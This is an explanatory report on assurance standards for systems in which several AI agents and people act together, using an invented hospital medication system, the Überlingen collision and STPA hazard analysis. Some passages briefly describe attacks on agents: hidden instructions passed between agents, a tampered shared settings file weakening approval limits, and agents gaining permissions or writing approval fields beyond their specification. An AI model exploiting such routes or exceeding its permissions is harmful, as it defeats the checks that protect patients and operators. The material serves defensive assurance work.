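# Assuring Systems in Which Several AI Agents and People Act Together: How Standards Must Change

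## What assurance standards ask for and how a mixed system differs

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that other people can check, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use. Passengers cannot inspect a railway signalling system and patients cannot inspect a radiotherapy machine, so they depend on someone else having done it properly. Much of the practice is set out in standards, documents in which expert committees specify what a developer or operator must do. Conformity assessment is the procedure for deciding whether a system meets a standard.

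Committees wrote most of these standards with a single product, component or AI system in mind, usually with a person supervising it. That assumption is less accurate when several AI systems and several people work on the same task and affect one another.

### From a hazard to a decision

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards for electrical and electronic technology. Its guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004) explains the start of the process with a small machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, an interlock must cut the motor's power and apply a brake before the blade can injure anyone.

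Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. For this machine, it might show that the cover must not rise more than 5 mm before the brake acts, and that the blade must stop within one second. These conditions describe the safety function, which is what the protection has to do. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the protection has to be. The engineers consider how severe an injury could be, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and how often someone lifts the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. IEC 61508 defines four levels of required dependability, called safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4. The guide's final requirement is that lifting the cover by 5 mm or more cuts the power and stops the blade within one second, at SIL 2.

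Now the developer has to show that a real machine meets this. The obvious evidence is a timed brake test, but a reader needs more than the result. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, a standard on assurance cases (ISO, 2022), gives each item of evidence four fields: the artefact itself, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. The brake test might apply to only one weight of blade, have some uncertainty from the timer and assume that someone replaces the brake pads on schedule. If the factory later fits a heavier blade, the test report no longer applies, even though it is still accurate for the original blade.

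Testing alone is not enough either. According to IEC's guide, such systems are usually too complex to test all their possible behaviour in practice. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how people specify, design, operate and modify the system, and these grow more rigorous as the SIL rises.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, with the evidence and context written down. For the blade, the argument is that the switch opens at 5 mm, the open switch cuts the power and applies the brake, and the brake stops the blade in under a second, so the requirement holds. ISO's definition is stricter. It calls for a "convincing and sound argument", where "sound" means, as in logic, that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. ISO also lists places where doubt can enter, including the relevance and trustworthiness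 of the evidence, the context, and the inference from supporting claims to the main one. The inference is easy for the blade because the components act in a fixed order and each does one thing, but it may well be the hardest part to establish when several agents adapt to one another.

Someone then decides whether the requirement has been met. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) defines conformity as fulfilling a requirement, and an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively. The organisation or an outside party can carry out the audit. A favourable decision on the blade covers that machine in the environment the requirement describes.

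### Three kinds of standard

IEC 61508 is a standard for functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Its requirements apply to technical systems that carry out safety functions. For example, a sensor that switches off an overheating motor provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat may protect against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input. Committees also use IEC 61508 as a base for standards on particular sectors and products, such as power drives. The product standards are component standards, which means their requirements apply to one product, part or AI system taken by itself.

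IEC 61508 takes some account of people and the wider system. IEC's guide counts any critical actions of a human operator as part of the safety-related system, and states that nobody can determine safety without considering the systems as a whole and their environment. However, someone has to draw the boundary and be able to write down what safe behaviour inside it would be.

The second edition, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still current. The proposed third edition of Part 1 clarifies the scope on artificial intelligence, human factors and security, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest (IEC, 2026). The ballot closes on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

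ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard whose requirements apply to an organisation. A hospital that adopts it must set up an AI management system, made up of the policies, objectives and processes through which it handles AI. Its managers have to consider the intended purpose of each AI system they use, determine the hospital's role towards it (such as customer or developer), and document the scope of the management system. They assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems they find. The scope can be one part of a larger organisation, so a pharmacy department could conform while the wards around it had no AI management system. Conformity is evidence that the hospital manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that a particular AI system picks the right dose. ISO counts the management of suppliers and partners among the relevant processes, but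 only from the point of view of the organisation applying the standard.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is an assurance-case standard that covers the form of the reasoning. According to the final draft of Part 1 (ISO, 2025), that part explains the concepts, Part 2 covers the structure of an assurance case, Part 3 relates integrity levels to the assurance case, and Part 4 gives guidance on achieving a claim and showing that it has been achieved. ISO states that Part 2 places no requirements on the quality of the contents. A developer can therefore write a well-formed case for a poor system, and readers must judge for themselves whether the evidence is enough. Developers must also maintain the case as the design, use or environment changes. The published Part 1 excludes the assurance of a service operated and managed on an ongoing basis (ISO, 2025), which leaves a gap for AI that a vendor runs as a service.

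### Agents, people and links

The vocabulary for systems of interacting agents is much newer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sets out most of the terms an assessor needs.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. This loop makes it an agent because it lets the system switch to another approach when one fails. A language model that only answers a question is not an agent. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Links include messages, shared files and shared resources, though shared files and resources are easier to overlook.

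Reid and colleagues focus on interactions between AI agents and mostly leave out those between AI agents and people. An assessor in a hospital has to examine both. A human agent is a person whose decisions are part of how the system works, whether as operator, approver, colleague or affected party. In a mixed system, at least two AI agents and at least one human agent affect what the others know or do. The links between them include the screen on which a doctor reads an alert and the signature that software later reads in the record.

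An interaction failure is an unacceptable outcome that arises from how agents combine, even if each meets its own specification. Reid and colleagues give a travel-booking example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on an accurate request that omits the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Nothing in the request contradicted that assumption. Such failures, they write, "do not decompose across individual agents", so examining the agents one at a time can miss them. The same is true of correlated failures, which occur together more often than they would if they were independent, for instance because two agents run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses.

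Reid and colleagues judge from conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026 that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare outside coding tools. But organisations do have several agents each, and these can interact through documents, calendars and codebases even if nobody planned a multi-agent system. An assessor who asks only for the official design may therefore be told that there isn't one.

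### Who governs the agents

Whether an assessor can get evidence about a link, or have the link changed, depends on who has authority over the agents at each end. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

- **Singular governance.** One organisation governs every agent and can impose controls on all of them. A company's IT help-desk agents, which sort tickets, route them and reset passwords, are an example.
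- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The example is a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, although people still do the talking on the supplier's side.
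- **Open environments.** No common authority binds the agents. A company's customer-service agent is in this position when an unauthenticated customer sends an AI agent of their own to deal with it.

When a vendor runs an agent on an organisation's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying one agent, so this arrangement does not by itself move the system out of singular governance. They also warn that a company may mistakenly believe it governs the whole system because it expects a human customer or supplier at the other end. If that person starts to use an agent, the system gains an agent that the company does not control, and the company may not notice.

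### The medication example

The worked calculations use an invented hospital system. An ordering agent reads patient records and drafts prescriptions. A checking agent from a different vendor screens each draft for dangerous doses and combinations. A doctor approves or rejects the draft, and a nurse gives the drug and records that it was given. Later, a supplier adds a restocking agent, which tracks the hospital's use of each drug, orders more, and updates a stock list that the ordering agent also reads.

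The hospital keeps a list of what each AI agent can do, with its tools and permissions. An agent's capability envelope consists of the listed abilities for which there is evidence. The ordering agent's envelope might include writing a draft but not releasing a drug.

At first the hospital has authority over both AI agents, so the system falls under singular governance even though the agents come from two vendors. The supplier has authority over the restocking agent, so adding it moves the system into the federated tier, provided that the hospital and supplier have agreed on common rules. The restocking agent also creates a new link, because a wrong entry in the stock list can now change what the ordering agent drafts. Adding it should therefore be a re-assessment trigger, meaning a stated change or event after which existing assurance evidence may no longer be relied on.

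IEC 61508 offers a useful way to reason about this example, but a real hospital could not simply adopt it as the rule. According to the Estonian edition of Part 4, EVS (2010), the standard's role as a base for other standards does not extend to medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, a separate series of standards for such equipment.

Suppose a doctor approves a normal adult dose on Monday, before a patient's kidney test has come back. On Tuesday the result shows that the patient clears the drug too slowly for that dose. The ordering agent renews the prescription unchanged, as its specification allows. The checking agent would normally flag the dose, but to reduce false alarms, its vendor has set it to treat a doctor's earlier approval of the same dose for the same patient as verification. The doctor has a long list to sign and, following hospital procedure, looks closely only at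 flagged drafts. This draft has no flag, so the doctor signs it and the nurse gives the dose. Both agents have passed the tests in their own component standards, the hospital's management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, and the doctor and nurse have followed their instructions. Yet nobody has compared the dose with the kidney result, because the doctor relied on the checking agent, which relied on the doctor's earlier approval. An analysis that covered both agents and the doctor together could have exposed this circular reliance, but neither vendor had reason to do one, since each was responsible for its own product.

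## Checking which assumptions in an existing standard no longer hold

In the hospital example, every person and product followed the rules that applied to them, so an auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong. An assessor also has to ask what must be true of the rest of the system for following each rule to improve safety. Standards for a single product or organisation often leave these conditions unstated. The seven conditions below are worth checking every time, because any of them can be false in a system of several agents and people.

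| Assumption | What to check in the mixed system |
|---|---|
| Safe parts with conforming interfaces make a safe whole | Can a message be valid and still lead the agent that receives it to do harm? |
| The participants are known at design time | Can an agent, tool or person join after the analysis? |
| Failures are independent | What do the safeguards share, such as a model, a settings file or a maintenance crew? |
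| The human is an attentive fallback outside the system | What can the person see, how long do they have, and which agents rely on their decisions? |
| Abilities are bounded by the intended use | What can each agent do with its tools and permissions, whatever its purpose? |
| One organisation answers for the whole | Who has the authority to change each link? |
| Evidence lasts until the design changes | What could change elsewhere and make the evidence out of date? |

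### Reading a clause

The assessor starts with the exact edition of the standard and a list of the AI agents and people in the system and the links between them. For each requirement, they write down what it applies to and who has to carry it out. They then identify the assumption behind it by completing the sentence "This makes the system safer only if...", check that assumption against the list, and mark it true, false or unknown. They should treat an unknown assumption as false until someone produces evidence that it holds.

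ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider the intended purpose of each AI system it uses, so the hospital must do this for one system at a time. The pharmacy might correctly write that the checking agent's purpose is to catch dangerous doses. But this makes patients safer only if the agent interprets the records it reads correctly. The agent treats the doctor's earlier approval as a verification of the dose, which it was not, so the assessor can identify the link where this condition fails.

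The assessor can then keep the requirement unchanged, keep it with the condition written beside it, add a new requirement, or stop counting the resulting evidence towards any claim about the whole system. In this case the hospital would keep the requirement and add another requiring someone to document what each agent infers from the information it receives. A requirement is usually still useful after a failed check; for example, the brake on the rotating blade still needs its timed test, however many other machines share the factory.

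Definitions, scope statements and notes need to be checked for assumptions as carefully as the numbered requirements, because standards often define the system's boundary there. It also helps if two people check the standard separately and compare results, since identifying assumptions takes judgement and someone who has worked with a standard for years may no longer notice them.

### The Überlingen collision

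On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The BFU, the German federal bureau that investigates aircraft accidents, published the official account, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, in 2004. Among other things, the report analyses, document by document, the rules that the crews and the controller were working under.

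Both aircraft carried TCAS II, a collision-avoidance device that tracks nearby aircraft and works independently of air traffic control. It first alerts the crew to traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed command to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate their initial advisories, so one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend.

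The aircraft were approaching at right angles, both at about 36,000 ft. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 ft.

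Either source of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 ft before the collision, so it would have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The BFU found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction on either aircraft. Of the seven assumptions, the one that failed most directly is that safe parts with conforming interfaces make a safe whole. Two protective systems could send opposite commands to the same crew, and the rules did not say clearly enough which one the crew should obey.

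The two crews also had different guidance. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The Boeing operator had based its training on a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which clearly described how to respond to an advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation rules, was meant to provide the common standard. But its operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict, which BFU considered incompatible with how TCAS works. The procedures also did not cover an advisory that coincided with a controller's instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, and a pilot could reasonably take that to mean the controller came first.

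The controller was also not supposed to influence an aircraft's flight path from the time its pilot reported an advisory until the conflict was over. This rule depended on the pilot reporting by radio, because the equipment did not transmit advisories to the ground automatically. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The controller, who was also handling a delayed Airbus at a second workstation, told investigators that he had not noticed the report. The independence of the two systems therefore did harm, because neither received timely information about the other's instructions to the crews.

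Several other defences were also missing, partly for a shared reason. Technicians were reorganising the radar sectors that night, which removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen and cut the main telephone line to neighbouring centres. BFU calculated that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe did get a warning on his own system more than two minutes before the collision, but could not get through by telephone. The backup telephone system had a separate fault, and the second Zurich controller had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Anyone who had counted these defences as independent would have overestimated the protection they provided.

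The danger of conflicting instructions was known before the Überlingen collision. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, describes an earlier event in which a controller's avoiding instruction was the opposite of the TCAS advisory. EUROCONTROL was still preparing the bulletin when the aircraft collided over Überlingen.

On 1 October 2002, within three months of the accident, BFU made its first recommendation to ICAO, asking for a rule that pilots must follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In May 2004 BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory, and that ICAO should develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. ICAO changed its operating procedures and now tells pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's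 instruction. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, notes that US-trained crews had been doing this all along.

Changing the equipment took longer. TCAS could already reverse an advisory partway through an encounter, but only under conditions intended to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft that would now be told to climb already had to be more than 100 ft above the other. Both aircraft were descending together, so the conditions were never met. In 2008 RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, published the specification for Version 7.1 of TCAS II. The new version detects when a crew is not following its advisory and can reverse the other crew's advisory even if the aircraft are within 100 ft of each other vertically. The European Union required it on existing airliners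 from December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

Both changes dealt with the combination. The rule established which instruction has priority, and the new equipment depended less on everyone following that rule. An assessor of a mixed system can check whether there is a similar rule wherever a person or agent may receive conflicting instructions, and how heavily the system depends on everyone following it.

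### The seven assumptions in published documents

**Parts and interfaces.** ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". This is a part, such as a braking controller, that the supplier designs before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier states what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker must confirm that those assumptions hold. This is much better than assuming that safe parts will work safely together, and IEEE 2846 goes further by covering assumptions about how other road users behave.

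Written assumptions are harder to check when agents exchange ordinary language. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, which can check that a field contains text but not whether the text includes an instruction that the next agent will follow. The paper also describes Cisco's A2A Scanner, which covers signatures, encryption and message formats for a protocol that agents use to communicate. By design, the scanner doesn't cover what happens inside the models at each end.

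The Agentic Security Initiative by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, usefully lists insecure communication between agents and cascading failures as separate risks. Security researchers are moving in the same direction. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, organises its analysis around execution that crosses from one principal (a party with its own identity and authority) to another. Earlier surveys were often organised by component or type of attack.

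**Known participants.** The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, directs organisations to vet third-party components and decide who is accountable for them. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, this works at procurement. A hospital can vet the restocking agent before signing a contract with the supplier. It cannot vet in advance a patient's own AI agent that starts messaging the ordering agent, or a new tool that one of the hospital's agents finds while running. OWASP relaxes this assumption of known participants by treating tools and plugins that agents combine at run time as a supply-chain risk.

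**Independence.** IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider common-cause failures rather than simply assume independence, but the common cause is hard to find when agents share software. In one scenario from Nguyen and colleagues, several agents take their approval limits from one central settings file. An attacker raises the threshold above which refunds need a manager's approval from $500 to $50,000, which weakens every agent's safeguard at once. Monitoring may miss this because the agents all behave alike, as they would after a legitimate update. Google's guidance on secure agents partly addresses the problem by combining model-based defences with a rule-based check that runs outside the model's reasoning. The two types of defence are less likely to fail for the same reason, although they could still share a settings file.

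**Human fallback.** Google's guidance also requires human controllers to confirm critical or irreversible actions. This protects people only if the controllers can see what they are confirming. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen that shows what one agent intends to do but not that a second will call a payment service and a third will alter a financial database. More agents can also produce so many requests that people approve them without looking. These threats follow from how such systems are built, but establishing how often they occur requires evidence on human supervision.

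Several documents already relax this assumption. IEC 61508 relaxes it for an operator's critical actions, and OWASP lists decision fatigue among its risks. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, is written for products that operate without human supervision, so a developer can't rely on an attentive driver to complete the argument. In the hospital, the doctor is both a fallback for the checking agent and a source of its data. An assessor should look specifically for this double role, because each role seems harmless when described separately.

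**Bounded abilities.** Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, starts with intended use, but it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and hazards that arise when nothing has broken. This wider scope is useful for AI agents, which can cause harm while working as built.

However, an agent's purpose does not reliably show what it can do, and a US Department of Defense guide to AI cybersecurity clearly relies on the assumption that it does. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the guide relies on administrators to set access rules explicitly and does not cover permissions that emerge from a conversation between agents. They argue that such permissions could emerge in AutoGen, a toolkit whose group chats let agents negotiate which tools should be available. For this check, the assessor needs the capability envelope, the full range of what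 an agent can do, but no one has fully specified that range if the agent can obtain new tools by asking another agent.

One assumption to check is that **a single organisation is responsible for the whole system**. The four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage) give an organisation duties to identify and respond to risks, including those involving several agents. But an organisation can carry out all four and still have no authority over another organisation's agent that is connected to its system. OWASP's guidance partly addresses this by covering the misuse of identity and privileges when one agent delegates to another.

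Überlingen shows that responsibility can be divided even in a heavily regulated industry. A Swiss centre was controlling aircraft over Germany under a letter of agreement. One aircraft was Russian and the other was registered in Bahrain. European aviation authorities had issued guidance on TCAS, but it had no legal significance for either aircraft because neither the states of registration nor those of the operators were members. This was closer to federated governance than to an open environment, since ICAO's rules applied to everyone, but those rules were unclear where the participants most needed them.

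**Lasting evidence.** Security agencies from the United States and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It requires a full evaluation before an organisation redeploys an updated model, which is sensible but does not cover changes in the agents around that model. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is broader, because it requires developers to maintain the assurance case when the use or environment changes too. UL 4600 further relaxes the assumption that evidence lasts by using safety performance indicators, which measure during operation whether the claims in the safety case still hold. The Zurich control room would have needed the broader approach, because temporary maintenance had removed some of the equipment the controller normally relied on, even though nobody had redesigned TCAS or his job that night.

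### Sixteen frameworks compared

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to measure these gaps across documents, in response to a request for information from NIST. They first compiled an 86-chapter description of how multi-agent systems are built. They then used generative AI to propose threats and required it to explain why each one differed from the risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final catalogue has 193 items in nine categories.

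Each of 16 frameworks was scored on every item, with 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2. OWASP's initiative had the highest coverage at 65.3%, followed by a US Department of Defense toolkit and a framework called ATFAA-SHIELD, both at 62.2%. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework had 48.7%, and a set of guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit had the lowest coverage at 6.2%.

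Direct mitigations were much rarer. Even OWASP scored 3 on only 28 of the 193 items (14.5%), and it averaged 1.798 over the whole catalogue. Across all the frameworks, the category with the lowest average was non-determinism (1.231), where the same request can lead an agent to different plans or answers. Data leakage averaged 1.340, and the exploitation of trust between agents averaged 1.369. Every framework got the minimum score on five items, two of which concern unpredictability in particular planning methods.

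The result on non-determinism is probably the most useful for an assessor, because it affects how long evidence stays valid. If an agent may plan differently tomorrow, one successful test is weaker evidence than one successful test of a mechanical brake. The exact percentages are much less reliable. The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 audit framework scored 2 on 79 items and never scored 3, which gives it 40.9% coverage even though it contains no specific technical controls. A general duty to supervise AI or manage its risks evidently counted as indirect coverage of many threats.

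How the catalogue divides threats also affects the totals. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 items each, together more than half of the catalogue, while injection attacks have seven. Splitting injection into 34 finer items would change every framework's percentage even if the frameworks stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues report no check on whether two scorers would agree. They also claim in the abstract that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. That can't be right if OWASP covers 65.3% of all the items, because a framework that covered at most half of each category would cover at most half of the total. In the body of the paper, they instead claim that no category's average across the frameworks reaches 1.6, which they treat as the level at which most frameworks offer meaningful guidance.

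The comparison covers security, mostly attacks, so it might miss an accident like the wrong dose in the hospital. None of the 16 frameworks is a functional-safety standard such as IEC 61508. The scores are most useful for choosing which documents to read first.

A more basic weakness of scoring documents by their text is that a well-worded provision can earn credit even if it is in the wrong document. In June 2002, just before the Überlingen collision, someone scoring ICAO's rules could have given them credit for a note on pilots who respond contrary to an advisory. BFU considered the note's wording adequate and clear, but thought it belonged in the rules of the air or the operating procedures rather than in Annex 10, which contains mainly technical specifications.

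## Finding the hazards that arise between agents

A hazard analysis starts from the same list of agents, people and links that the assessor used to check the standard's assumptions. The developers' diagram is rarely good enough, because developers draw the links they meant to build. The assessor usually has to make the list from scratch, and it's worth taking time over, since nobody will analyse a link that is missing from it.

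### Making the inventory

The entry for a person records their role, what they can see and what they decide. The entry for an AI agent needs more detail. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a language model that does the planning. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop. It turns the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model and sometimes contains approval checkpoints. The scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and connections to other services. The inventory should list all three because different people may control them. The ordering agent's vendor could replace the model overnight, while the hospital's IT department decides which databases the agent can reach.

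To find the links, the assessor can take every ordered pair of participants and ask whether the first can change anything that the second reads or needs. With one doctor, one nurse and three AI agents, the hospital has 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. Only a few of the answers will matter. Suppose the ordering agent writes a short note in the patient's record to explain each draft, and the checking agent reads the whole record. A note such as "dose confirmed" then works as a message to the checking agent, although nobody designed it as one. The restocking agent counts drug use from the nurse's entries, so a nurse who records doses late affects what the hospital buys. Agents can also affect each other through shared resources. If the restocking agent's monthly report slows down a server that the checking agent also uses, the checking agent might miss its time limit and drafts might reach the doctor unscreened.

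The next item is authority, meaning who may instruct, overrule, stop or reconfigure each agent, and whose instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. The rules had left that priority unclear for the crews at Überlingen.

The last part is the capability envelope, which includes only abilities backed by evidence. A useful entry is narrow. "Reads kidney results from the hospital's own laboratory system, tested on 500 records" is better than "reads test results", which would also cover an untested case such as a scanned letter from another hospital. People tend to assume that an agent can handle such cases because a person with similar skills could, but this assumption works badly for language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the models' abilities as "spiky". A model may solve expert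 programming problems and then fail to make a basic web page. The evidence should also come from repeated trials, since an agent may respond differently to the same input on another day.

### Abilities that nobody specified

An agent may be able to do things that its developers never intended or tested. The inventory should include these possible abilities, but they don't belong in the envelope because there is no evidence for them. The assessor can keep them in a separate list beside the envelope.

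The easiest way to fill this list is to start from what the tools and permissions allow, whatever their intended purpose. Suppose the IT department gave the ordering agent a database account so that it could save drafts, and the account can write to any field in the patient record, including the one that holds the doctor's approval. The agent's specification doesn't mention this, but a general-purpose language model can very likely write the database command to do it. The entry would be "could record an approval; permission confirmed, behaviour never observed".

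The hospital can then remove the permission, test for the ability, or assume in the hazard analysis that the agent has it. Removing the permission usually takes the least work. A few failed attempts in testing are weak evidence that the agent can't do something, because small changes in the wording of a request can greatly alter what a model does. An assessor should write "cannot" only where something outside the model prevents the action.

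Some abilities exist only when two agents act in combination. For example, the ordering agent can write to the record but cannot send email. If another agent emails summaries of the record to outside clinics, text written by the ordering agent can leave the hospital. The table of who can write and read what, which the assessor already needs for the links, also helps the assessor find these combined abilities.

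### Why examining each part misses the problem

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common method of hazard analysis. An engineer lists the components, asks how each could fail and works out what the failure would do to the system. This works well for finding out what happens if the checking agent's server goes down.

It works less well on the earlier case of the kidney patient's renewed prescription, in which every agent and person did what they were supposed to do. An experienced engineer might still write "passes a dangerous dose" in the checking agent's row, but would then probably look for the cause inside that agent, such as a software bug or a gap in its drug database, and find nothing.

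As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents can come from component failures and also from unsafe interactions between components, even when none of them has failed. Analysts ask whether the people and machines that are supposed to keep a process within safe limits do so.

### STPA step by step

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages, which analysts carry out in order.

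The analysts begin with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. For the hospital, two losses are enough, namely a patient harmed by a drug and a patient harmed by the lack of one. The analysts then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. "The patient is receiving a dose that their kidneys cannot clear" is therefore a hazard, but "the checking agent has a bug" is not. Negating a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "no patient may receive a dose that their kidneys cannot clear".

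The second stage is to build the control structure, a model of who controls what. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. It receives feedback and issues control actions, which are commands or decisions that change something. The hospital's control structure is small.

| Controller | Control action | Directly affects | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Drafts or renews a prescription | The doctor's list of drafts | Patient record, stock list |
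| Checking agent | Flags a draft | What the doctor looks at closely | The draft, patient record, earlier approvals |
| Doctor | Approves a draft | What the nurse may give | Drafts and flags |
| Nurse | Gives the drug | The patient | Approved prescriptions, the patient's condition |
| Restocking agent | Orders more of a drug | The shelf and the stock list | Recorded use of each drug |

The table shows the doctor's two roles, because the approval is a control action in one row and the checking agent's feedback in another. The kidney result is in the patient record, but the doctor gets it only by opening the record.

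In the third stage, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They take each action in turn and ask whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways: because the controller doesn't provide it, because the controller does provide it, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts for the wrong length of time. For the doctor's approval, the answers might be:

- The doctor does not approve an antibiotic that the patient needs.
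- The doctor approves a dose that the patient's kidneys cannot clear.
- The doctor approves a dose before the kidney result is back.
- An approval meant for three days stays in force for three weeks.

Mylius has the analysts wait until later to ask how likely any of these is, or whether a safeguard already exists. Asking now would tempt someone in the hospital to cross out the second answer because "the checking agent would catch it".

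The fourth stage explains how each unsafe action could happen. These explanations, called loss scenarios, may involve a breakdown, but they often involve a wrong process model, which is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. In the kidney case, the doctor and the checking agent each have a process model in which the other has already checked the dose. Writing down both models makes it easy to see that the two rely on each other for the same check. The analysts can then require that a new kidney result cancel the verified status of any earlier approval that depends on it.

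### Teams of controllers

STPA's usual questions concern one control action at a time. This suits a system in which a supervisor watches over an automatic controller, but it suits teams less well. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) contrasts a supervisor, who sets a goal, watches and intervenes, with team members, who establish roles, change who has authority and coordinate as they go.

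Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a February 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, extends STPA to hazards that arise between controllers. STPA-Teaming adds nine dynamics of collaboration to the control structure. Analysts then look for unsafe combinations of control actions by several controllers, considering gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Finally, they look for causes of those combinations in how the team works together.

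In the hospital, there is a gap if no one is responsible for comparing an approved dose with a later test result. There may be an overlap if a doctor tells the nurse by phone to give a missed dose while the ordering agent, finding no record of that dose, drafts a replacement. A transfer happens at the end of a shift, when the day doctor's unsigned drafts pass to the night doctor and each may think the other has reviewed them. There is a mismatch between responsibility and authority when a nurse must stop a wrong dose but cannot put a prescription on hold in the software.

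The number of combinations grows quickly. The hospital's five control actions, each either provided or not, make 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If each action can be right or go wrong in any of STPA's four ways, there are 5⁵ = 3,125, and even that count leaves out most of what matters about the order of the actions. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to keep the number manageable and to automate part of the work. An analyst can apply the same general idea by hand, for example by treating the two AI agents and the doctor as one unit and asking whether a prescription can leave that unit without anyone having checked the dose against current results. The analyst needs to look at the individual actions only if the answer is yes.

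Combining the two methods gives the hospital at least these four hazards.

| Hazard | How it arises | A requirement that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A patient receives another patient's drug | One action: the nurse gives it to the wrong person | Scan the patient's wristband before giving the drug |
| A patient goes without an urgent drug | One action: the doctor approves the draft too late | Alert a second doctor when an urgent draft is waiting |
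| A patient keeps receiving a dose their kidneys cannot clear | Only in combination: the ordering agent renews, the checking agent raises no flag and the doctor signs | Cancel the earlier verification when a new result arrives |
| A first-choice drug stays scarce although the supplier has plenty | Only in combination: the ordering agent holds some back and the restocking agent orders from recorded use | Give the restocking agent a count of patients who needed the drug but got a substitute |

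Ordinary STPA can find the kidney hazard through the doctor's approval, as it did above. The scarcity is harder to find because no single action looks wrong. Suppose patients need 100 doses of the drug each week. Every Monday the restocking agent fills the shelf to 25% above the previous week's use, which is 125 doses. The ordering agent keeps a fifth of the shelf for emergencies, which leaves 100 for patients. Then a delivery comes up short and the shelf holds only 100. The ordering agent prescribes 80 doses and uses a second-choice drug for the other 20. The restocking agent records that 80 doses were used, adds 25% and fills the shelf to 100 again.

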